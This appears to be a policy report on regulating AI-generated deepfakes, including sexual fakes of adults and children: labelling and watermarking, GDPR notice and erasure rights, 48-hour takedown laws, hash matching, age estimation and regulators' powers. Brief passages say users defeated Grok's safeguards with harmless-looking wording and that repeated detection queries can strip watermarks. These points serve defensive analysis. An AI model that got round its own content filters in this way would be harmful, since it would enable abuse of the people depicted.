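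The AI Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the one used in privacy debates. It covers objects, places and events as well as people, and the Commission includes people who don't exist but plausibly could. A company that advertises with an image of a realistic invented customer may therefore have to label it, even though it contains nobody's personal data.

The labelling duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this exemption covers someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. Under the GDPR, a man who posts a fake of his colleague on a public account is usually a controller, with duties towards her, but the AI Act doesn't require him to label the picture unless he regularly earns money from such posts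 or makes them as part of his work.

X would not have to label his post either, since a platform that only distributes other people's pictures is not a deployer. However, xAI runs the @Grok account and chose to have it publish its pictures automatically, which is a good argument for treating xAI as a deployer as well as a developer. xAI could reply that the user decides what to make, or that anyone reading the thread can see the picture is fake. If a regulator accepted either argument, nobody would have to put a visible label on most of the pictures that @Grok makes for private users.

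Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in satire and art, but they can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in the credits of a film. This lighter rule applies only if the satirical or artistic nature is evident to the audience. If a picture both informs and entertains, the ordinary labelling rule applies. The lighter rule doesn't reduce the depicted person's rights under data protection law.

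### How marks work, and how they fail

Companies mainly use two kinds of mark. Signed provenance metadata is a record in the file that AI made or altered the picture, with a digital signature that shows whether anyone has tampered with the record. A watermark is a pattern in the picture itself, too faint for people to see, that detection software can recognise. Metadata can carry more information, but anyone can strip it, and a screenshot doesn't keep it. A watermark is harder to remove, so it is more likely to survive a repost, though heavy editing or a deliberate attack can still damage it.

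The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) therefore asks developers to use both for pictures and video. Independent experts drafted the code, which says that in most cases no single technique is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, goes further, concluding that no existing technical solution meets all four requirements. This is an expert judgement and doesn't show how many marked pictures lose their marks on a particular social network, but it is a good reason not to treat an unmarked picture as genuine.

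The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June, and the Commission and the AI Board later accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Developers who sign it also promise to do the following:

- forbid users, in their terms or documentation, from deliberately removing metadata marks
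- avoid stripping existing metadata marks from pictures that users upload, where this is technically feasible
- offer a detection tool, normally free of charge
- make their detection tools work together by 2 February 2027.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the German image-model company Black Forest Labs. xAI is not on the published list. Companies that don't sign aren't breaking any rule, but they have to prove in some other way that their marks are good enough, and they can expect more questions from regulators.

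Several companies already share some of the technology. According to Massin (2026) in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Google is working with companies including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Apple on transparency tools such as its SynthID watermark.

The detection tools could help depicted people as well as journalists. A woman who finds a fake of herself could upload it to a developer's tool and learn whether that company's system made it. Under the code, the company must treat her upload as sensitive and delete it immediately after the check. But until the tools work together, she may have to try each company's tool separately.

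She will not normally learn from the tool who made the picture. The European Commission wants marks to show how a picture was made, not who made it, and says developers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects ordinary users, including dissidents and journalists, but also harassers. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected to the second draft of the code because it did not make clear which details in signed metadata count as personal data. Under the final version, developers should not add privacy-sensitive details unless they are strictly necessary or a user asks for them.

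The marking rules are again weakest for open-weight models. A developer must ensure that a complete AI system marks its output, even if the system is given away, but has no such duty if it publishes only a model. The Commission merely encourages developers of such models to build marking in. Someone who runs a model at home may also be able to switch the marking off.

### What the GDPR requires companies to tell people

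Article 13 of the GDPR applies when a company collects personal data directly from a person, such as a user who uploads a selfie. The company must tell the person at that moment who it is, why it wants the data, what legal basis it has, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights the person has. A privacy notice shown before the upload can do this.

Article 14 applies when a company gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned. If a man uploads a photograph of his colleague, the company must give her much the same information as if she had uploaded it herself, and must also tell her what kinds of data it has and where they came from. The European Commission confirms that organisations using AI to make deepfakes of living people may have to give those people this information, in addition to any label for viewers.

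The company must inform the person within a reasonable period of no more than a month. If it intends to disclose the data to someone else, it must inform the person by the time it first does so. An image generator returns the edited picture to the user within seconds, so on a literal reading the company should inform the colleague almost immediately. Few image services could do that, because they normally have a picture of the person's face but no contact details.

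Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a company doesn't have to inform someone if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under Recital 62, relevant factors include the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards. A developer that trained a model on a billion web pictures has a strong case for the exception. But a company that relies on it must still take appropriate measures to protect people's rights, including making the information public.

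Other exceptions apply, for example, if the person already has the information or if telling them would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The second exception could cover someone making a picture as a birthday surprise, but the purpose must be lawful, so a company could not rely on it just because its customers don't want their victims to know. National exemptions for journalism and art may also apply.

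### When the company does not know who is in the picture

The company should not run facial recognition on every upload to find out whom to inform. That would create a far worse privacy problem than it solved, and under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not collect extra information to identify someone just to comply with the regulation. *EDPS v SRB* also supports the company if it has no means of identifying the person.

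How easily a company can inform the person depicted depends on how it received the photograph. When a user asked @Grok to alter a picture in a woman's own post, her account name was in the thread, and X already had a way to send her notifications. An automatic message that somebody had requested an edit of her picture would have taken little work, so the company would struggle to argue that informing her required disproportionate effort. It would be better still to send the message before publication and let her refuse, because a notice that arrives with the finished picture may come too late to prevent the harm.

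When a customer uploads a photograph of someone else to a private app, the company may not have that person's name or contact details. In that case, it should publish a notice for non-users that anyone can read without an account. The notice should explain that customers may upload pictures of other people, what the company does with those pictures, when it deletes them, and how someone who thinks they have been depicted can get in touch. Naming the company in the picture's metadata would make the notice more useful, because a person who found the picture would know which company to ask.

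The company can also ask the user to inform the person shown. This works for a family photograph, but not at all for a nude image made without the person's knowledge. Under the EDPB's reasoning on smart glasses, the company can't transfer its own duty to inform people by having the user tick a box.

None of this warns most victims before a stranger makes the picture, which is what they would want. A public notice satisfies the law because notifying each person individually is impractical, whether or not many people read the notice. Practical protection for people the provider can't identify has to come from blocking harmful edits and deleting uploaded photographs as soon as possible.

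### Does openness help abusers?

A detailed account of a filter can show people how to get around it. Users defeated Grok's safeguards with harmless-looking words, and a published list of blocked terms would have reduced the trial and error this took. Unlimited access to a detection tool creates a similar risk, because an attacker can keep altering a picture until the tool no longer finds the watermark. The European Commission's code therefore requires developers to protect access to a detection tool where uncontrolled use could compromise the marks.

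However, this objection applies to only part of what the Statement asks for. A company can publish the categories it blocks, how many harmful test requests got through and how many lawful ones it stopped, without publishing its test prompts. An abuser who learns that 13% of harmful requests succeed has a reason to keep trying, but could learn the same thing by trying requests for an afternoon. Regulators and depicted people have no comparable way to find out, particularly when the service is private.

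A company should give the exact prompts, thresholds and unrepaired faults to regulators and trusted testers in confidence. Once it has fixed a fault, it can describe the fault publicly, as software companies commonly do with security holes. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on acceptable use, the penalties for breaking them and the address for complaints, because knowing these doesn't help anyone get past a filter.

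## How can a depicted person get an image removed?

A depicted person may have to send separate requests to the website that shows the picture, to search engines and to the company whose software made it. US and British law now give platforms 48 hours to remove intimate pictures. Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to respond, while the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no fixed deadline. A successful request usually removes one picture but leaves the generator able to make another.

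The EDPS and the other signatories set no deadline for removal, so the timing depends on the law that applies.

### From discovery to report

Suppose a friend tells a woman that a realistic nude of her is on a social network. She has no account there and doesn't know who posted it. Before reporting it she should save the web address, the username and a dated screenshot, because the post may disappear and the police may want evidence. (This applies only to pictures of adults, since keeping a sexual picture of a child can be a crime.)

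She then has to show that she is the person in the picture, and a recognisable face is enough even if the body is invented. Under the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, she declares that the picture is an intimate image shared without consent, that she is its subject, and that her report is truthful and in good faith. She also gives her contact details and enough information for the company to find the picture. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a signed request with the picture's location, a short good-faith statement that she did not consent, and her contact details. Neither law lists an identity document as a requirement, and both let someone else report on her behalf.

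Under the GDPR, a company can ask a depicted person for more proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who she is. Asking everyone for a passport would be hard to justify and would deter people who already fear exposure. An email from a work address that matches her name may be enough.

The depicted person also needs a way to submit a removal request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, points out that the American act protects people without an account. The FTC suggests letting people report an image directly from the image itself, and wants platforms to give each request a number so that the requester can track it.

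### Which law, and how long?

| Route | Pictures covered | Deadline | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR request | Any picture that is her personal data | Normally one month to respond | The company must take reasonable steps to tell others it has shared the picture with |
| DSA notice | Anything illegal under EU or national law | None fixed | Usually one notice for each address |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Real intimate pictures and realistic fakes | 48 hours | Known identical copies |
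| UK rule | Intimate pictures that it is a crime to share | 48 hours at most | Copies the company identifies as the same or substantially the same |

Under the GDPR, a depicted person can demand erasure if the company has no lawful ground for the picture, as with realistic pornography made without her consent. The company must act without undue delay and tell her within a month what it has done. A simple case should take far less time. If the request is complex or she has made many, the company can take two more months, but it has to explain the extension within the first month.

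Rectification, the right to have inaccurate data corrected, could help when a news site can replace a doctored photograph of an arrest with the original, but not when someone wants a fake nude removed. An objection is most useful when a company relies on legitimate interests, for example to keep a depicted person's portrait for training. If she disputes a picture's accuracy or has objected to its use, she can also ask the company to restrict its use while the company checks. The company may then store the picture but generally can't go on showing it.

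Requesting erasure under the GDPR is slow, but it covers images that the 48-hour rules mostly miss, such as bikini pictures and invented scenes of someone crying or being arrested. The company can refuse if it needs the picture for freedom of expression. This exception matters for satire of a politician but hardly at all for a nude of a private person.

Anyone, including the friend, can send the host a notice under the Digital Services Act. The notice should explain why the picture is illegal and give its exact address. The host must confirm receipt and decide in a timely and careful way, which could mean hours or weeks. After receiving a precise notice, the host can lose its protection from liability if the picture is obviously illegal and it doesn't act quickly. If the host removes the picture, it must tell the person who posted it why, but it may reveal who complained only where strictly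 necessary.

In the United States, the FTC began enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act's platform rule on 19 May 2026, a year after the president signed the act. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* explains that the rule applies to social networks, messaging services and many other sites where users post content, but not to email or broadband providers. As in the act's criminal part, a fake has to be realistic. It must also show nudity or sexual activity, so an ordinary bikini fake isn't covered.

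Platforms that break the rule risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools and appear to have no removal process, but told them the letters were not a formal finding that they had broken the law.

The rule covers forums and also businesses that regularly publish, host or supply intimate content shared without consent. If one of these companies argued that it is exempt because it makes pictures and doesn't run a forum, the FTC would have a second argument for applying the rule to it.

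The act's criminal provisions have already led to a prison sentence. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated explicit images and threats of violence against many victims. The case concerned Strahler's own conduct, so it doesn't show whether platforms remove images on time.

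The UK's 48-hour duty took effect on 29 June 2026 and covers search engines as well as services where users share content. It requires them to have "proportionate systems and processes" designed to take reported pictures down as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours, so one late removal is not automatically a breach. The rule defines intimate images more broadly than the American one, because the sharing offence it relies on can cover pictures of a person in underwear.

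A company can refuse to remove a picture if it thinks the picture isn't intimate image content, or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor acting for her. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, said in September that it would consult by the end of the year on adding the deadline to its codes of practice. Companies have therefore had to meet the deadline before getting detailed guidance on it.

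### Copies and digital fingerprints

Other sites may copy the fake nude before the network removes it, as happened with the *Russmedia* advertisement. Reporting every copy by hand would be exhausting.

StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults act before a copy appears online. The depicted person selects the picture on their phone or computer, and software on the device calculates a hash, a digital fingerprint that companies also use to recognise known abuse images. Only the hash is sent to StopNCII's database. Participating companies compare it with pictures on their services and can block a match or send it to a moderator. Other companies won't detect the picture through StopNCII, so the person still has to report it to them.

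An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so services that look for near-duplicates use another kind of hash. PDQ, a method published by Meta, reduces a picture to 256 ones and zeros that reflect its broad pattern of light and dark. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of those positions on average, while a smaller or slightly brighter copy may differ from the original in only a few. Under a common setting, two pictures match if they differ in at most 31 positions.

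Raising that limit catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Heavy cropping or rotation can still defeat the comparison.

Hash matching also usually misses a newly generated variant. If the man who made the first nude uploads the same portrait and asks for a different pose, the result has a new pattern and therefore a new hash. The woman can't submit a hash for a picture she has never seen, either. Hash matching does protect her well against people who repost an existing picture.

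The two 48-hour rules treat altered copies differently. American platforms must make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies", a phrase that, read narrowly, excludes cropped versions. The British rule also covers copies that are "substantially the same", but only once the company has identified them as such. Neither phrase clearly covers a new image of the same person in a different pose.

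In May, Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching to certain services (*Detecting intimate image abuse*, 2026), and the measure took effect on 30 September. Those that don't use it must show that something else works equally well, and they risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue if they fail in their legal duties. A match is meant to lead to a judgement about whether the picture is illegal, so deletion need not be automatic.

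By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services (*Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, 2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK. Blocking means fewer people near the depicted woman will see the picture, but the picture stays online, and she may find it harder to check whether it is still there.

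The UK government promised that victims would have to report a picture only once. The 48-hour duty doesn't achieve this, because it starts separately for each company that receives a report. A planned official registry could come closer. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says ministers must designate a body, such as the Revenge Porn Helpline, to give internet companies information about these pictures.

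### Search results

A search engine can keep showing a link, a thumbnail or a humiliating page title after the picture has been taken down. In the EU, a depicted person can ask the search engine to remove results that appear in searches for their name. This makes the picture harder to find, but the page remains available to anyone who has its address.

Shultz and colleagues criticise the GDPR process because it handles one web address and one person at a time. They found 47 records from CFAKE, a deepfake pornography site, in Google's results more than a month after authorities seized the site in June 2026. Nearly four months after the seizure, searches for ten members of the European Parliament still returned CFAKE results. Those links no longer led to pictures on the site, but they still connected the members' names with pornography.

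Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a seized site automatically. This makes sense for a site that existed only to host abuse, because hundreds of people would no longer each have to make the same request. It would be riskier for a general forum, where thousands of lawful pages might be removed from the results because of one illegal section.

### If the company refuses

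If a company refuses a request made under the GDPR, it must give the depicted person its reasons and tell her that she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. The complaint is free, and the authority can order the company to erase the image, but it may take much longer than the month the company had to respond.

Under the DSA, a platform must let people challenge its decision through a free internal complaint process for at least six months, and a human must be involved in the review. The depicted person can then go to an independent dispute body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Small companies are generally exempt from both duties. This is a serious weakness, because most of the 200 sites that Shultz and colleagues searched are small, and many are registered or hosted outside the EU.

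In Britain, people who report an intimate picture are entitled to a faster complaints procedure. Ofcom checks whether a company's system works but doesn't rule on individual pictures. The US rule has no formal appeal, but the FTC asks platforms to explain why they have left a picture up. If 48 hours pass without a result, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to TakeItDown.ftc.gov. A report there can help the agency build a case, but it doesn't oblige the platform to review the picture again.

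### What deletion leaves behind

After the social network deletes the post, the man who made the picture still has his copy. The company behind the generator may still have the portrait he uploaded, his prompt and the finished picture.

The woman should therefore send the developer a separate request. Under the GDPR she can ask what data it holds about her and where that data came from, and demand that it erase the portrait and the outputs. The developer needs information to find them, such as a copy of the picture, its web address or the approximate time it was posted. If the man used a private app and she has never seen the result, she may not be able to provide any of this.

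The order of her requests matters because if the developer erases everything immediately, it may destroy the records that would identify the man. She can first ask the developer to restrict its use of the material and keep it for legal proceedings, then have it erased afterwards.

A developer could also store a hash of her portrait and refuse to edit that photograph again, but this would not stop somebody who uploads a different photograph of her. Blocking her face would cover other photographs too, but it would require facial recognition on every upload.

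Erasing a person's data from a trained model is harder than removing an image. If the person's pictures were in the training set, the developer can delete them there and leave them out of the next model. Removing what an existing model has learned may require retraining, and a filter on the person's name leaves that information in the model. For most private individuals, erasing training data hardly matters because the likeness comes from a photo that a user uploads. A removal request therefore can't replace safeguards that block the editing of such photos.

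Section 102 of the Crime and Policing Act could eventually let a criminal court in England and Wales order an offender to delete his own copy of the picture, together with other intimate pictures of the same person. Disobeying could lead to up to five years in prison. The section is not yet in force and will not apply to offences committed before it is. Another part of the act, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to supply a nudification tool, so the police may also have a case against the site the man used.

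### How quickly do companies respond?

There is little public evidence of how quickly companies remove images. X Corp. told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had removed 126 posts after Canadian reports, but the findings don't include the number of reports, how many X rejected or how long the removals took. It is therefore unclear whether X removed most of the reported posts or only a small share.

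X Corp. and xAI promised the OPC quarterly reports, which should cover how well the companies remove harmful content and handle complaints. The reports will be useful for judging the removal process only if they include response times and rejected requests. Both companies also accepted a recommendation that an independent third party audit Grok's safeguards every year.

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

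The experiment was small, used pictures of people who did not exist, and took place before both 48-hour rules, so it can't show how X performs now. But it is strong evidence that the slow responses were not a technical problem. US copyright law gave X a legal reason to remove reported material promptly, while no federal law at the time did the same for intimate images.

Copyright can still help some people. If the original was a selfie, the woman probably owns the copyright and can object to an altered version. If a colleague or a professional took the photograph, somebody else normally owns the copyright. Who took the photograph seems an odd basis for deciding who is protected from sexual abuse.

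### Do short deadlines cause wrongful removals?

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious harm but calls the American act "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform risks a penalty of $53,088 if it leaves up a picture that it should have removed. If it removes a lawful picture, it loses only one post, and the act protects it from liability for removals made in good faith. With 48 hours to decide and thousands of reports to handle, a cautious company will delete a reported picture before checking whether it is lawful.

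Someone could abuse the removal process by reporting a lawful picture as intimate and non-consensual. The targets might include an adult performer whose former partner wants to damage her income, or a journalist who has published evidence of abuse by soldiers. The American act requires the person reporting to make a good-faith statement, but it has no specific penalty for lying in that statement and gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to contest the removal.

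The British rule partly addresses the problem by letting companies refuse a report they don't believe. However, only the person who reported the picture can use the faster complaints procedure. A performer whose lawful video is removed has to use the ordinary procedure even if her income depends on the video, which is hard to defend.

The best reply to Miers is that wrongly leaving a nude up does much more harm than wrongly deleting a picture, because a platform can restore a deleted picture but can't recall one that a woman's colleagues have already saved. The 48-hour rules also cover a narrow class of pictures, and a moderator can usually tell whether a picture shows nudity without making a political judgment. Consent is harder to judge, but when a private person reports a fake of herself, the report is fairly good evidence that she didn't consent.

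A short deadline is justified for sexual fakes of private individuals, and a platform can reduce the damage from false reports by hiding a disputed picture while it checks. The objection to short deadlines is stronger for commercial pornography, where consent is common and false reports can be profitable. It would be stronger still if governments extended a 48-hour rule to everything in the Statement, because a moderator can't reliably decide in two days whether a picture of a politician is defamatory. The number of pictures platforms restore after complaints would show how often they remove pictures wrongly, but X's count of 126 removals doesn't include that number.

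## What more is owed to children?

Companies that run image generators owe children extra protection, both as people shown in pictures and as users. If a photograph shows a child, the generator has to detect this and block any sexual edit, even if the child or a parent agrees. If the user is a child, privacy law requires safer default settings and explanations that a child can follow. Fake nudes that pupils make of classmates are a separate problem, because the victim and the offender are both children. In the text the EDPS published, the regulators ask for "enhanced safeguards" without distinguishing between these situations.

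### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and works to remove it. Its analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated CSAM images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 they found in all of 2025, as Pandey reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. These figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

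The low number of still images found in 2025 complicates the comparison. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) put the 2025 total at 8,029 images and videos, 14% more than in 2024, so the 2024 total was about 7,000. According to a government factsheet on the UK Parliament's Crime and Policing Act, the IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385%. That means it found only 13 videos in 2024, and nearly all of that year's total must have been still images. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025. But the latest figure is high even compared with 2024, because at that pace the IWF would find more than 12,000 still images in a year.

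The totals also depend on where analysts look. The IWF found 3,512 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute. One such search can change a year's total. The totals don't measure how many children are affected, because some people generate large sets of images of the same child, as the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains.

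Children's own reports are closer to the harm that worried the Statement's signatories. Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, lets people under 18 in the UK report nude or sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the images were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the images in 268 of the 420 reports met the legal definition of CSAM, but the claim that they were faked comes from the child. Children have only been able to mark images as faked since 2025, so part of the rise may reflect wider use of that option.

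None of these figures can be added to the estimate of about 23,000 sexualised Grok images of children, which used a broader definition.

### Estimating the age of someone in a photograph

A generator usually has no record of a depicted person's age, so it has to estimate. The software finds the face, measures its features and compares them with patterns it learned from photographs of people of known age. This is much less intrusive than facial recognition because it doesn't require identifying the person. Other clues can help, such as a school uniform or the word "classmate" in the prompt.

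Age estimates are least useful around 18, where a small error can change whether someone is treated as a child. In a 2024 evaluation by the American standards agency NIST, the most accurate program was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on visa photographs. Suppose a generator's software has the same average error at every age, its estimates are too high as often as too low, and its errors follow a bell curve. The company can treat everyone whose estimated age is under 18 as a child, or use a more cautious limit of 25.

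| Real age | Treated as a child with a limit of 18 | Treated as a child with a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 98% |
| 22 | 15% | 78% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 10% |

With a limit of 18, the software would mistake 40% of 17-year-olds for adults. A limit of 25 would cut that to 2%, but the software would then treat most 22-year-olds as children.

Results on a social network could be worse, because visa photographs are clear and show the face from the front, while people post pictures with filters, make-up and poor lighting. NIST also found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's, which is a serious weakness when most of the known victims are girls. Newer software may be more accurate, but a company would still need to test it on the kinds of photographs its users upload.

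The cautious limit of 25 is clearly worth it for sexual edits, because the company would need an adult's explicit consent for those anyway. Some adults would still lose out, such as a 22-year-old swimwear model who wants to retouch her own catalogue pictures. But if the company blocked every edit of anyone who looked under 25, a father couldn't put his daughter in a dinosaur costume for a birthday invitation, and blocking that edit would protect nobody.

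### Why developers cannot freely test for CSAM

A developer can test whether a model will produce CSAM by prompting it to do so. In the UK, a developer whose test produced such an image could be committing a crime, because the law prohibits making or possessing these images even if the child doesn't exist. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025 acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced significant legal risk. They therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed.

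Most companies have had to use indirect tests instead, according to AISI. For example, a developer can check separately whether a model produces realistic children and whether it produces explicit pictures of adults. If the model does both, it can probably combine them. But these tests don't show whether the filters would catch the combination, which is what the developer most needs to know.

The UK Parliament has given ministers the power to create a legal defence for testers they authorise. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but ministers can't authorise anyone until they make regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. The defence can also cover tests for intimate fakes of adults, so it could improve the evidence on safeguards for adults.

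Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. They can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. AISI says the safeguards will have to stop sensitive material from leaking and protect the wellbeing of the researchers who see it.

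These are good reasons to be strict, but under the plan to authorise only a small number of organisations, a developer without authorisation would have to wait for somebody else to test each new version of its model. That would interrupt the continuous testing that the government calls critical in its own memorandum.

Testing before release can't prevent all misuse, because offenders can download an open-weight model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The IWF found a webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The Crime and Policing Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, not at ordinary AI developers. It was not yet in force in August 2026.

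AISI and the American child-protection nonprofit Thorn have published a voluntary protocol for companies, which also covers websites that host models. Including these sites is useful because they can remove a model trained for abuse even when the original developer has no control over it.

### When the user is a child

The ICO's Children's Code has applied in full since September 2021. It covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the company didn't design them for children. An image app can't avoid the Code just by writing "adults only" in its terms. The ICO considers breaches of the Code when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law, but a breach is not an offence in itself.

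The Code requires a child's settings to be highly private by default unless the company has a compelling reason not to make them so. An image generator should therefore keep a child's pictures private until the child decides to share them. It should not let strangers use the child's likeness, and training a model on the child's uploads by default would be hard to justify.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission published its *Fundamentals for a Child-Oriented Approach to Data Processing* in December 2021. The *Fundamentals* require a company that relies on legitimate interests to ensure those interests do not interfere with the child's best interests at all, which is stricter than the GDPR's ordinary balancing test.

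The Fundamentals also entitle children to receive information themselves, even when a parent has consented. The GDPR requires companies to use clear and plain language, especially when they address a child. For a ten-year-old, "Everyone can see this picture" beside the button is more useful than a privacy notice. A fourteen-year-old also needs to know that making a fake nude of a classmate can be a crime, and where to get help if someone does this to them. Parents and teachers need different information, such as whether the app can edit photographs of real people and how to report a picture.

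### The privacy cost of age checks

To give children stronger protection, a company has to know which users are children or give every user that protection. Both the UK Code and the Irish Fundamentals allow the second option. It is the better choice for privacy settings, because adults can change them and nobody has to prove their age, but it doesn't work for features that only adults should have.

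Asking users for their date of birth reveals little about them, but a child can lie. Checking identity documents is more reliable, but it creates a collection of documents that criminals may want to steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

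A company can use facial age estimation and ask for a document only when the result is close to the age limit. This works better for users than for depicted people, because a user who gets the wrong result can appeal, while the stranger in an uploaded photograph doesn't know about the check. Alternatively, a separate service can check someone's age and tell the app only that the person is over 18. The EDPB's 2025 statement on age assurance favours the least intrusive effective method and warns against using age checks to identify or track people.

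Other laws also require age checks. On 8 September 2026 Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened its first formal investigation under the country's Online Safety Code, into X. It will examine whether X's age checks stop children from seeing pornographic or extremely violent videos (Molloy, 2026, *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*). Under the code, asking users to state their age is not enough. The regulator is also concerned that X's parental controls are hard to find and that X doesn't point them out to new users. The maximum fine is €20 million or 10% of relevant annual turnover, whichever is greater. The case concerns what children can watch on X, so a finding against the company would not decide whether Grok adequately protects children who appear in photographs.

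Britain is considering controls on devices themselves. The British culture department's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (DCMS, 2026) announced legislation to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. The controls would need a new law because Ofcom has no power over devices under the current law, as Martin reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026). They could stop a child from sending a real nude or opening a fake one, but would do little to stop an adult from making a fake out of an ordinary school photograph.

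### When pupils make pictures of classmates

Surveys suggest that this happens in many schools, though most pupils are not directly involved. In the summer of 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, surveyed high-school students in the United States and found that 15% knew of a sexual deepfake from the previous school year that showed someone connected with their school. Hundreds of pupils can hear about the same picture, so this figure doesn't measure how many were victims.

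Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 that autumn. About 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 2% admitted making one. The 2% figure is probably too low, since few people would admit it even in an anonymous survey. Both surveys took place more than a year before the surge on X, so they can't show how common the problem is now.

In England, a pupil who makes a realistic nude of a classmate under 18 can be guilty of a CSAM offence, and so can friends who keep or forward it. Children can be prosecuted from the age of ten, although the police can record the offence without taking the case to court. This discretion is sensible because a thirteen-year-old who forwarded a picture once is very different from an adult who trades in them. Ofcom's new rules, due to take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, would require platforms to permanently ban adults who share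 CSAM, but as Martin describes it, this requirement does not extend to children.

The main British guidance for schools on nude images, last updated in 2024, already covers AI-generated pictures. Staff should report the incident to the colleague responsible for child protection, and should not copy, forward or deliberately look at the picture. Even saving a screenshot could be an offence. A school can still write down usernames, dates and the name of the app, and help the pupil use Report Remove.

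The IWF and Britain's National Crime Agency warned parents in July 2026 that criminals can easily turn everyday photographs into realistic abuse images. They advise parents to make their accounts private or share pictures only with a list of close friends. This makes it harder for strangers to find photographs of a child, but protects her much less from classmates, who may already follow her account or can photograph her at school.

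## What have the regulators done since, and what powers do they have?

Canada's privacy commissioner ruled against X Corp. and xAI in less than five months, but had no power to order changes to Grok or fine the companies. The British and Irish regulators can do both, but neither had announced a decision by early December 2026, about ten months after they opened their cases. Authorities in Italy and Brazil have issued orders, including one against a satirical television programme.

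### What each regulator can do

Once a regulator has found a breach of its own country's privacy law, what it can do next varies a great deal.

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a national authority can demand documents, reprimand a company, order it to change how it handles data, and ban the processing temporarily or permanently. Under Article 83, a company that breaks the basic principles, or has no legal ground for generating a picture, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failing to design proper safeguards or carry out a required impact assessment, the limit is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, these limits are €200 million and €100 million. A ban could hurt the company more than either fine, because it would have to switch off the function until it had fixed the problem.

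Britain has kept a very similar system. The ICO can demand information, assess how a company handles data, order it to comply, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (ICO, 2026).

Canada's commissioner can investigate, publish findings and make recommendations, which a company can reject. The commissioner can then apply to the Federal Court, normally within a year of the report. In the Grok case, that deadline is about June 2027. The court can order the company to change its practices, but it considers the evidence afresh and doesn't have to accept the commissioner's conclusions.

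The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) used the Grok case to ask for the power to issue orders and impose fines, and for a legal requirement that companies assess high-risk projects in advance. In its AI strategy, the government had promised to modernise the privacy law. The day before the findings came out, it introduced a separate bill on the safety of social media and AI chatbots.

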